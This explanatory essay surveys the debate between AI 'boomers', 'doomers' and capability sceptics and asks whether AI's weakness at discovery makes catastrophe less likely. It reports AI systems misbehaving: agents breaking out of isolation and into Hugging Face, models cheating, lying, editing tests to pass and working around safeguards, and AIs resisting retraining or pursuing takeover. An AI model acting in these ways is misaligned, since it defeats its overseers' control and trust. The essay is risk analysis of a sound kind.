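# AI boomers, AI doomers, and whether AI's difficulty with discovery makes catastrophe less likely

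## What boomers and doomers disagree about

"AI boomers" and "AI doomers" are nicknames for two camps in the debate over advanced AI. Boomers, whose name has nothing to do with age, expect advanced AI to bring great benefits with only a small risk of catastrophe, so they want it soon. Doomers think there is a substantial probability that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from people. Many people who hold this view reject the "doomer" label. A third group, the capability sceptics, doubt that AI will soon be powerful enough to bring about either outcome.

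Among other things, the sceptics think AI systems are good at reworking what people already know but bad at discovering anything new. If the sceptics are right, and if more computing power won't soon fix the problem, AI may be unable to speed up its own development very much, and there would be less reason for one of the doomers' main worries. Some boomers use this argument too, although it fits poorly with their other beliefs.

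### Where the names came from

"Doomer" is the much older term. The etymologist Barry Popik traces its popularity to web forums about peak oil, the idea that the world's oil production was about to go into permanent decline. In his example from February 2005, a forum member proposes grading the others on a scale from optimists, who expect no effects, through moderates, who expect serious but survivable effects, to doomers, who think it's all over for the human race. The word now has a similar meaning in AI, except that the feared cause is AI rather than a decline in oil production.

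By 2023 journalists were applying "doomer" to AI, but they had no settled name for the other side. The headline of DW's *AI* (2023), a November 2 report on the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, contrasted "doomers" with "tech bosses". An expert comment from the University of Oxford on the same summit contrasted doomers with "optimists". An essay online by that August, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, used "boosters".

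The term "boomers" came into use during the crisis at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On November 17, 2023, its board sacked the chief executive, Sam Altman, explaining only that he "was not consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to quit, according to Helfrich, in *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, and Altman soon returned. Meanwhile, reporters looked for an ideological quarrel behind the sacking. On November 19, The Economist's *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) described a fight for dominance between "doomers and boomers". NPR's *People disagree about the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, which Connecticut Public (2023) carried on November 21, credited the magazine with the terms, and the presenter explained that they did not refer to baby boomers. An earlier pairing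 of the two words may well exist, but none has surfaced. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, published in Fortune on November 19, still called the boomers "accelerationists".

In The Economist's account, the doomers wanted stricter regulation because they believed that unchecked AI threatened humanity's existence. Many of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose concerns include extinction by AI. The boomers wanted governments to leave AI alone, and subscribed to "effective accelerationism", the view that AI development should speed up. Their most vocal member was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had written that June on the website of his firm, a16z, that AI will not destroy the world "and in fact may save it".

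The two camps also had different commercial interests. According to The Economist, doomers tended to work at rich firms that had moved early and kept their models proprietary, while boomers tended to work at smaller firms that were catching up and liked open-source software. Strict rules would suit the early movers. The pattern had exceptions even then, since Meta, a large firm, gave its models away. It fits worse now, as Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in the camp that wants to go faster. Both camps have motives for their views, but a motive is weak evidence about whether a view is true.

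Both camps have persisted. When Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company in May 2024, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) described Altman's policy of quick release as the Silicon Valley consensus. In September 2026, Africanews described two entrenched camps with a cautious group between them, and reported that most doomers worked at AI companies, in academia, or both.

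### Why two names are too few

That list of doomers includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he saw a 10% to 25% chance of AI destroying humanity but expected things to go "really, really great" otherwise. His estimate makes him a doomer, although his hopes for AI and his job make him look more like a boomer.

People also define the words differently. The Economist defined doomers by their fear of extinction. Two days later on NPR, David Kiron of MIT Sloan Management Review defined them by worries about manipulation, misuse and a decline in human creativity, and never mentioned extinction. *some reasons to not say doomer* recounts how its writer had assumed the word meant someone who puts the chance of disaster above about 80%, then asked around at a party and got several different definitions. The essay also objects that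 outsiders mostly choose the label for people who haven't adopted it, and that it recalls the jeer "OK boomer". Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI* describes four groups named by the investor Reid Hoffman: doomers would stop AI, gloomers expect it to take people's jobs whatever anyone does, zoomers want to develop it at full speed, and bloomers (his own group) want to keep developing it with some caution.

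Hoffman's scheme is finer-grained, but it still sorts people mainly by how they feel about powerful AI, and it has no place for someone who doesn't expect powerful AI at all. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the question of whether AI will transform society comes before whether the change will be good or bad. They call anyone who expects the transformation a "transformationalist", whether hopeful or fearful, and anyone who doubts it a "skeptic". Helfrich, who works on the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh and counts herself among the doubters, likewise observes that boomers and doomers both believe artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks.

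So there are three sides, and which two of them agree depends on the question.

| Question | Boomers | Doomers | Capability sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon be enormously powerful? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is extinction or permanent loss of control a serious prospect? | No | Yes | No |
| Is too little regulation a bigger danger than too much? | No | Yes | Often yes |

Sceptics such as Helfrich want rules for harms that already exist, like biased models and the treatment of the gig workers who clean up their output, while doomers want rules to prevent a future disaster. The two groups can support the same bill and still think each other's reasons a distraction. On extinction, sceptics can side with boomers instead. At the Munk Debate in 2023, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher whom the press usually puts with the boomers, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist on the sceptical side, argued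 together against the claim that AI poses an existential threat.

Boomers and doomers can agree that AI will be very capable and still disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Liron Shapira, a doomer who hosts a debate show, interviews Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist. Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", even though he expects AI to be improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human.

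Fisher and Severini go further, claiming that the whole dispute about AI's future rests more on philosophical assumptions about technology and history than on technical facts. That seems true of some of the dispute, but less true of the part about discovery, since people can give AI systems unsolved problems and check the results.

### What the forecasts are about

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or some other permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Permanent rule by machines would qualify even if they killed no one, but a plague that killed half the world would not, because the survivors could rebuild.

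A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they give to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The number is hard to interpret without a specified outcome and date. Axios reports Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25% for a stated outcome, but gives no date. Narayanan gives a probability of zero by a stated date, but he also gives a 5% chance that silicon bodies will have replaced every human body by 2050. Anyone who counts that as extinction would put Narayanan's p(doom) at 5% or more.

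*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every kind of intellectual work, including chemistry, law and military strategy. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. The standard example of failure is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which Helfrich retells. Somebody gives a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI works out that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and that their bodies contain atoms it could use, so it kills them. It feels no malice and understands its instructions, but its goal leaves out nearly everything its makers cared about.

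*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than humans. In a fast takeoff, a laboratory might have a system about as good as its own researchers in January and one whose work none of them could understand by June. A slow takeoff would take years or decades, leaving time to pass laws and correct mistakes.

People who predict rapid AI progress usually have *recursive self-improvement* in mind, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. Suppose an AI finds a more efficient way to train models. Its successor, trained that way, finds the next improvement sooner. If the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24 however many generations there are. No real process could keep halving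 forever, but it wouldn't have to continue for long to leave people behind. If each generation instead takes as long as the last, progress is steady. The speed of progress therefore depends heavily on whether AI can do the part of the research that shortens the next round.

### What counts as discovery

Take a baker whose bread comes out flat on Mondays.

She knows that dough made with dead yeast does not rise. If someone tells her that today's yeast is dead, she can conclude that today's dough won't rise. This is deduction, because the conclusion was already contained in what she knew. If she instead concludes from ten flat Monday loaves that next Monday's will also be flat, she is generalising over cases. Her conclusion goes beyond the evidence, but it introduces no new concept, since it is still only about Mondays and flat loaves.

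Suppose it occurs to her that nobody heats the kitchen on Sundays, so the dough is too cold to rise on Monday morning. Her list of loaves doesn't include temperature. She has inferred something that would explain the list if it were true, which philosophers call abduction. Abduction is much less secure than deduction, because the real cause could be bad flour delivered on Mondays or a Monday assistant who forgets the salt.

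Abduction is only the middle part of discovery-type reasoning, as the term is used below. The baker first had to notice that flat Monday bread was worth asking about. After her guess, she has to test it, say by heating the kitchen one Sunday, and if the bread is still flat, she has to drop the guess and look for another. Critics of AI see its weakness at different steps in this process. A system might, for example, produce many guesses but be very bad at dropping them.

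Discoveries also differ in depth. The baker already knew about cold kitchens and only had to connect hers with her bread. But until the nineteenth century, nobody could have explained flat bread by saying that the yeast had died, because nobody had established that yeast was alive. An AI might manage ordinary discoveries, which draw on known causes, and still fail at those that require coming up with a new one.

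The *discovery obstacle* is the claim that current AI methods are weak at this kind of reasoning and that more scale will not soon fix this. Its main proponents are the capability sceptics. The psychologist Steven Pinker comes close to it in a letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, who replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker argues that any intelligent system, however clever, is limited by its need for knowledge "attainable only by observation and experimentation". Alexander answers that successive models have plainly become more intelligent and will at some point pass humans. Both claims could be true, since a superhuman scientist would still have to run experiments, though it might need fewer of them.

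Boomers who argue that AI's difficulty with discovery makes catastrophe less likely must also explain how AI will deliver the benefits they expect. Kiron's boomers look forward to better medicine and new scientific breakthroughs, which a machine that can't discover anything won't supply on its own. They have to claim that AI will be good enough at discovery, perhaps with human scientists directing it, to transform medicine, but not good enough to set off a runaway improvement in AI. That position is coherent, but much narrower than the claim that there is no need to worry because AI can't really think.

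### The argument in four steps

Written out, the reassuring argument goes like this:

1. AI is weak at discovery, and will stay that way for some time.
2. So AI cannot automate AI research.
3. So there will be no fast takeoff.
4. So an existential catastrophe is less likely.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. The opening claim might be false, or it might have been true of models a few years ago but not of today's. If it is true, AI might still automate AI research, because much of that research is writing code, fixing crashed training runs and trying many versions of a known method. Enough of this work may add up to rapid progress without any new concepts. If AI can't automate the research, a human researcher's idea might still lead to a fast takeoff, provided the computers needed to exploit it already exist. And without a fast takeoff, catastrophe might still come slowly, or through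 people using ordinary AI for terrible purposes.

People who doubt that AI can make discoveries don't always feel safe from it. The guest in Shapira's *AI Took His Job, But He's Trying to Stay Optimistic*, a laid-off software developer who goes by Asian Dad Energy, says that AI cannot produce novel innovations and that doomerism is getting out of control. But he also says that civilisation's present structure makes it "almost comically easy" for AI to take over large parts of it.

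Doubts about individual steps also compound. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, should give the whole argument a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the argument fails, one reason to expect safety is gone, but that doesn't by itself show that catastrophe is likely. Whether an AI that is excellent at discovery would be dangerous still depends on its goals and on who controls it.

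## The optimists' case

People who don't expect AI to destroy humanity give different and sometimes contradictory reasons. Boomers think AI will become enormously powerful and stay under control. Other optimists also expect powerful AI but think society will absorb it slowly. Others doubt that intelligence can grow until its owner rules the world. Few of them argue mainly from AI's weakness at discovery, though their arguments may still depend on it.

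### Powerful and good

In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen argues that more intelligent people tend to get better results in nearly everything, and that AI can give everyone more intelligence by providing a patient tutor for each child and a tireless collaborator for each scientist. He concludes that developing AI is a moral obligation. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, he adds that slowing AI development will lead to deaths that faster development would have prevented.

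He thinks the fear that AI will decide to wipe us out is a category mistake. Living things want to survive and defeat their rivals because they evolved that way, he argues, but AI is code that people write, own and run, and nothing in its history gives it such desires.

But a system can behave as if it wanted something without having evolved to want it. A chess program has no desire to capture queens, but it captures them because that helps it win. Doomers expect that a very capable AI with almost any goal will tend to seek more resources and try to stop people from switching it off, because both would help it achieve its goal. They call this *instrumental convergence*. Andreessen's point about evolution rules out one possible source of hostile behaviour, but not this one.

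Andreessen also complains that doomers offer no testable hypothesis. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say they can't find a standard argument or a single text to answer. One reader objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence. Both sides have a point. No one would survive to confirm a forecast of extinction, but parts of the doomers' case can be tested, as can Andreessen's belief that people will control the code they own.

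An incident in July 2026 tested the optimists' case. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they worked out how to communicate. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. The incident was far from extinction, but for a while OpenAI did not control agents it owned.

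Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, goes further than Andreessen. Its best-known leader is Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos. He and his allies argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, that life and markets are examples, and that AI is the next step. Even if they are right about how the universe behaves, it doesn't follow that people should help the process along, or that they would survive the next step.

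Some of the movement's sympathisers noticed the problem. Prakash Narayanan, the techno-optimist who puts the chance of doom by 2050 at zero, told Shapira that he carried the e/acc label for less than a year. He had thought it just meant wanting AI sooner. Then he read Nick Land, a philosopher whose work inspired the movement, and disliked its enthusiasm for a future without humans and the fascism he saw around it. He still wants AI sooner. If someone is calm about doom because they wouldn't mind machines replacing people, their calm isn't evidence of how likely the replacement is.

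### A game with many players

Prakash Narayanan bases his own confidence on economics. He describes AI as a multiplayer game, whereas in the doomers' story, as he sees it, a single player improves itself, pulls away from everyone else and takes over. He says that self-improvement needs computers, computers need data centres, and "someone's gotta pay for this". Data centres also take time to build. Meanwhile, other companies run their own AIs and have every reason to stop a rival from taking the whole market. He calls an AI that grows without limit, with nobody paying for it, a perpetual motion machine.

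Part of this argument is clearly right. An AI can't get a power station just by thinking, and a world with ten comparable AIs is harder to conquer than a world with one. But companies are already buying the computers for ordinary commercial reasons, and an AI that later got out of control could use what they had built. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone expect to make roughly $760 billion of capital investments this year, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026).

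Competition also protects people only if the competitors don't combine against them. The Hugging Face agents are some evidence that they might. But those agents all belonged to one company, so the incident is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's AI would side with Google's.

Even if the AIs never combine, a balance of power among them could still leave people out. Rival European empires checked one another for centuries, but this did little for the people they colonised. Markets give people influence as long as they have money to spend or work to sell. If AIs come to earn most of the money, businesses can produce what AIs buy, such as chips and electricity, and the economy can boom while humans get poorer. The argument from competition must therefore also assume that people will keep enough wealth or legal power to have a share in the balance of power.

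Even if Prakash Narayanan were right about all this, it would support a low probability rather than zero. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, because updating means multiplying the odds by a number that measures how strongly the new evidence favours the hypothesis, and zero times anything is zero. He seems partly aware of this, because in the same interview he puts his p(doom) between "probably 0%" and "maybe 5%". The difference matters because a 5% chance that everyone alive will die would justify enormous precautions.

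He also points out that at least four billion people don't believe in doom by 2050, but this is weak evidence because most of them have never looked into the question.

### Powerful but slow to matter

Other optimists think the boomers and the doomers both overestimate how quickly inventions change the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool rather than something like a separate species. A normal technology can still have major effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They use the phrase to describe AI now, predict its foreseeable future, and recommend how to treat it.

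The prediction depends on distinguishing four stages that people tend to conflate. Arvind Narayanan's slides on the paper illustrate them with software. *Invention* produces a new method or capability, such as a large language model. *Innovation* turns it into a product, such as a code editor with the model inside. *Diffusion* begins when people start using the product, for example to make simple apps for themselves. *Adaptation* occurs when society reorganizes around what is now possible, such as when everyone comes to expect software tailored to them. The stages move at different speeds. A better model speeds up invention, but a hospital still has to retrain its staff.

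This is why factories took a long time to benefit from electricity. Owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor, kept the old layout, and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work, which didn't require a better kind of electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI in fields where mistakes can kill to lag decades behind its capability, because institutions and regulators can't adapt quickly. They also distrust benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A model can pass a law exam and still be unable to do a lawyer's job, because the exam covers only the skills that are easy to test. If they are right, people will introduce powerful AI into the power grid and the army gradually, and will be able to watch how it behaves and refuse to go further.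 They therefore advise policymakers to make society resilient, reduce uncertainty about how AI will develop, and avoid drastic measures that would do harm if AI turned out to be controllable.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens thinks the optimists are probably closer to right than wrong that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035. But she objects that this is the wrong test, because AI could arrive gradually at first and still change human life more than any earlier technology did. She calls it a non sequitur to conclude from a gradual start that AI is like earlier technologies.

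Another problem is that adoption is slow only on average, and the people who matter most for AI risk adopt quickly. Anthropic says that its AI model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge, so the company didn't wait decades to adopt its own tool. Criminals don't wait for regulatory approval either. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to think AI will take a long time to replace doctors, but much weaker reasons to think that an AI laboratory will change slowly or that an agent that has escaped from one will follow the usual procedures.

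### Pinker against Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has criticized the concept of superintelligence itself since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In a passage that the blog Marginal Revolution posted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he says the doomers start from a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". Long chains of reasoning deserve suspicion because each step makes the conclusion less probable, and this also applies to the argument that AI's weakness at discovery makes catastrophe less likely.

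On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that debates before an audience are a spectator sport. He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximiser, and explained why. Alexander soon replied, and Pinker published a much longer essay in November.

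Pinker mainly objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power. He says doomers place animals, dull people, clever people and AI on a single scale, then extend it to omniscience. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. A bat is better than any physicist at finding moths in the dark, and it makes little sense to measure their intelligence on the same scale.

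*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes a related argument against how the AI industry talks about intelligence. Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that went into it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, graded GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a smart high-school student, and expected AGI by 2027 if the trend continued. Both claims require a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence, and nobody has shown that such a scale exists. Two researchers who collected experts' definitions of intelligence found about 70, no two quite alike.

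Alexander answers that he needs only the everyday sense of "intelligent," in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He mentions a joke paper from 2017 that "proved" machines could never be larger than humans, since a thing may be tall but thin, or long but flat. In the everyday sense of "larger," a cruise ship is still larger than a person.

He also has evidence that abilities are correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He reports a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores. If you know that one number for a model, you can predict most of the difference between its score on a test and other models' scores.

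Alexander has the better argument about whether intelligence needs a scale. If an AI beats people at every task that matters, it outranks them whatever units are used. Pinker's objection works against Altman's logarithm, which is a claim about amounts, but Alexander's argument requires only a ranking.

The evidence for a single factor gives Alexander less support. It covers only abilities that somebody has written a benchmark for, and most benchmarks ask questions whose answers the examiner already knows. The sceptics dispute whether the ability to find new explanations rises along with the rest. Alexander accepts that AI is uneven today, but expects that if everything keeps improving, even its weakest abilities will eventually overtake ours. That is true if the weak abilities improve at a decent rate, but one that barely improves could stay below ours for a very long time. He also says there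 is no compelling reason to put the ceiling just below the human level. That is fair, but it doesn't tell us how far above that level the ceiling is.

Pinker also objects that even a brilliant system needs observation and experiment. An opinion piece in The Korea Times gives two historical examples. The Los Alamos laboratory, where Oppenheimer, Bohr and Feynman worked, accounted for only 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while about 80% went on plants that produced uranium and plutonium. In 1903 Samuel Langley had government money and a far more powerful engine than the Wright brothers, but his aircraft crashed into the Potomac. According to the version in News India Times, *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence*, the Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. AI does best where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding and mathematics, but a cure for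 cancer requires trials on living bodies, which take years to respond.

These are good examples, but they don't all support Pinker's argument. The share of the budget that went to Los Alamos doesn't measure how much the scientists mattered, and Oppenheimer told Congress that there would have been no bomb without them. The Wrights beat a richer rival by thinking of a cheaper experiment. If part of intelligence is finding cheaper experiments, the need for experiments limits it less than Pinker suggests. The limit also varies by field. It is severe in medicine but much looser in software, which makes up a lot of AI research.

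Pinker also objects to the motives the paperclip story gives an AI. According to the Chinese technology site IThome's summary of his letter, he thinks the story confuses intelligence with the desire to dominate, and also assumes an AI that pursues one goal with insane single-mindedness. He has made the first objection for years. In an earlier exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* replied that he had overlooked instrumental convergence. They seem right, because the paperclip maximiser doesn't need a desire to dominate in order to kill people who might switch it off.

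The complaint about single-mindedness is stronger. Today's language models weigh many considerations, and developers train them to respect limits, so they don't look much like a machine that maximises one number. A doomer has to explain why a more capable successor would treat human survival as a consideration it can drop, and Pinker has to explain why it never would.

Alexander says that Pinker has doubted each new generation of models since GPT-2 in 2019. In 2023, when models still failed to work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, Pinker wrote that he doubted AI would improve exponentially. Alexander had predicted in 2022 that larger models would overcome failures of this kind, and they did. IThome reports that Pinker has since conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't foresee how recklessly companies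 would release them. This record should lower confidence in his judgment of what AI can't do, but it has less bearing on his claims about AI's motives, which are a separate question from its capabilities.

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with a forecast of Alexander's that may fare worse. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then releases biological weapons because people have become an obstacle. Pinker notes that Alexander and his co-authors called 2027 the single most likely year, which was about six weeks away when he wrote. This is a little unfair, because the date referred to the arrival of very powerful AI. The scenario puts the killing in mid-2030, and the co-authors' median dates were later than 2027.

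Pinker also cites Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the quarrel, Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". He is right that nobody calculated them from data, and estimates that vary that much aren't precise. But the imprecision hardly affects what anyone should do. A government that put the risk at 20% would take much the same precautions as one that put it at 33%, and very different ones from a government that agreed with Prakash Narayanan.

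Pinker and Alexander are closer on practical questions than their tone suggests. Robbins observes that both think AI is dangerous and want regulation, and that neither wants a ban. Pinker worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained agents, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Alexander wants better safety research too, but would also slow development by international agreement. The case for slowing down depends largely on how soon one expects AI to become superhuman.

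### The right direction at the wrong speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) examines three forecasts that are common among people who work on AI safety: AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each forecast combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Williams broadly accepts the direction but doubts the speed and scale, which is where he thinks sceptics should concentrate. He calls this position "responsible AI scepticism" and counts Pinker and Arvind Narayanan as responsible sceptics too.

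Williams considers this position responsible because it gives up the bad arguments. He doesn't call today's systems fancy autocomplete, claim that progress is about to stall, or suppose that human thought has some ingredient machines could never copy. In the week he was writing, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, so those arguments had become hard to defend anyway.

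One of his general reasons for doubt is the rule of thumb that crazy things rarely happen and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The superintelligence forecasts describe the largest and fastest change in human history, within a few years. Most predictions like that have been wrong, so it makes sense to start out doubting these.

However, the rule that "crazy things rarely happen" has a poor recent record in AI, as Williams points out. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. A forecast of 50% would have given that outcome more than twenty times as much probability. This is only one question, and a prediction about a mathematics contest is far less extraordinary than one about the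 whole economy, but it shows how badly the rule can do in a field that is changing quickly.

Williams also has some crazy expectations. In Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, he says that AI has begun a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, and much faster. So he has already set the rule aside once, and he disagrees with the people he calls crazy about how far to set it aside. He admits that he knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism. He says responsible sceptics must therefore accept that the crazy people might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in societies' decisions.

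His essay is therefore reassuring only about timing. If he is right, machines far more capable than people will still arrive, but people will have longer to prepare for them.

### If AI became excellent at discovery

If AI became as good at discovery as the best scientists, boomers should welcome it, because the cures that Andreessen promises are discoveries. Which of the reasons for calm would still hold then?

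If AI could make discoveries, the arguments about motives would be neither stronger nor weaker. Andreessen and Pinker claim that intelligence brings no desire to dominate, which concerns what an AI would seek rather than what it could find out. Their opponents' reply would be equally unaffected. But who was right would matter much more, since a hostile AI that could make discoveries would be far harder to stop.

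Most delays in adoption would also remain. A hospital that needs ten years to change its procedures would need about as long if a machine had thought of the new treatment, and cells would grow no faster in the laboratory. But these delays protect people only from an AI that has to work through hospitals and regulators. Inside an AI company, invention would take less time, and adoption is already quick.

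If AI overcame its difficulty with discovery, Pinker's picture of a machine that is good at some problems and bad at others would be much less reassuring. It reassures only if the gaps last and are in important areas, and discovery is the most important gap anyone has proposed. Williams would lose much of his reason to expect slow and uneven self-improvement. He could still argue that crazy events are rare, but that argument would be weaker because another crazy event would have happened.

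The argument from competition could go either way. If every company's AI became good at discovery at about the same time, the balance among them might hold. But if one AI found a way to get ten times as much out of the computers it already had, it wouldn't need a new data centre or investor to pull ahead, and its rivals wouldn't know what to copy.

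## The pessimists' case

The doomers' argument is easiest to examine as five premises:

1. AI can become better than people at the skills that confer power.
2. Training doesn't reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend.
3. Most goals make resources and self-preservation useful.
4. An AI that could win a conflict with people need not warn them first.
5. If it wins, people may get no second attempt.

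Much of this comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The best-known recent version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Reviewers divide their argument differently. For example, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* counts three explicit premises and two implicit ones.

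### The power to win

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that aeroplanes and nuclear weapons once seemed unattainable, but physics permitted them. According to Lawfare's review of their book, they conclude that no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones either. This shows only that superhuman AI is possible. AI's current abilities are better evidence that superhuman AI might be close. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, cite Mythos, an Anthropic model that by March had turned out to hack as well as a nation state.

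Paul Christiano co-invented the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and he led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In three lectures last November, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said he expects AIs to have an advantage in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. He thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster.

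Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* treats this as the weakest part of the book's argument. It predicts that AI will solve long-standing problems, but argues that Yudkowsky and Soares wildly overestimate how much AI will transform the world and underestimate how easily people can keep control. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses them of smuggling their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. If "intelligence" means the ability to get what you want, a superintelligence will get what it wants by definition, but that isn't evidence about what anyone can build.

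The complaint about definitions doesn't affect Christiano's version, because people can measure hacking and persuasion separately. The point about control is harder to answer, because an AI would need people or machines to act for it. Doomers reply that people are already handing over the access it would need. Cotra (2026) recalls in *Science and speculation* that researchers used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human in the loop. People have now done all three. An AI might still lose to a government determined to stop it, but it wouldn't have to escape confinement first.

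### Goals nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI as "grown, not crafted". Engineers set up a language model as billions of numbers, and a training procedure adjusts them until the model's output scores well. The engineers don't write a goal into the model. The score depends only on what the model does, so two goals that produce the same behaviour get the same score.

Suppose a company rewards a model whenever the software it writes passes a set of tests. A model whose goal is working software and a model whose goal is passing the tests will both write working software, as long as there is no easier way to pass. If the company then lets both models edit the tests, only the second will change them to make its software pass.

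Something like this has already happened. Christiano says current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Cotra says there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to finish a task.

According to Understanding AI, many people in the industry expect superintelligent AI to arrive and be powerful, but disagree about whether its makers can give it good goals. An optimist can point out that a large research community is working on this problem, and that a model that cheats on a coding test hasn't tried to hurt anybody. Christiano answers that developers can't yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher Shapira interviews in *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless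 Sociopathic AI"*, expects the next kind of AI to be less friendly than today's.

The cheating is good evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that an AI's real goals leave no room for people, and the cheating is much weaker evidence of that. A model might learn both to seek high scores and to really care, to some extent, about its users, and nobody knows which would matter more in a far more capable successor.

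### Why it would want power

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so becoming more intelligent wouldn't by itself make an AI kind. His version of instrumental convergence covers survival, acquiring resources, keeping the final goal unchanged, getting smarter and improving technology.

Keeping the goal unchanged is the least obvious of these. If an AI's goal is to make paperclips and its makers try to retrain it to make staples, it has a reason to resist, since it would make fewer paperclips after retraining. An AI with the wrong goal may therefore try to stop people from correcting it.

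For years this was only an argument, but there is now a little evidence for it. OpenAI's runaway agents acquired resources and internet access in the summer of 2026. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, they also took self-sacrificial action. Self-sacrifice fits Bostrom's theory too, because he expects an AI to value survival mainly as a means to its goal. Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face developed much as an attempted takeover would, but he says the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or try to take over completely.

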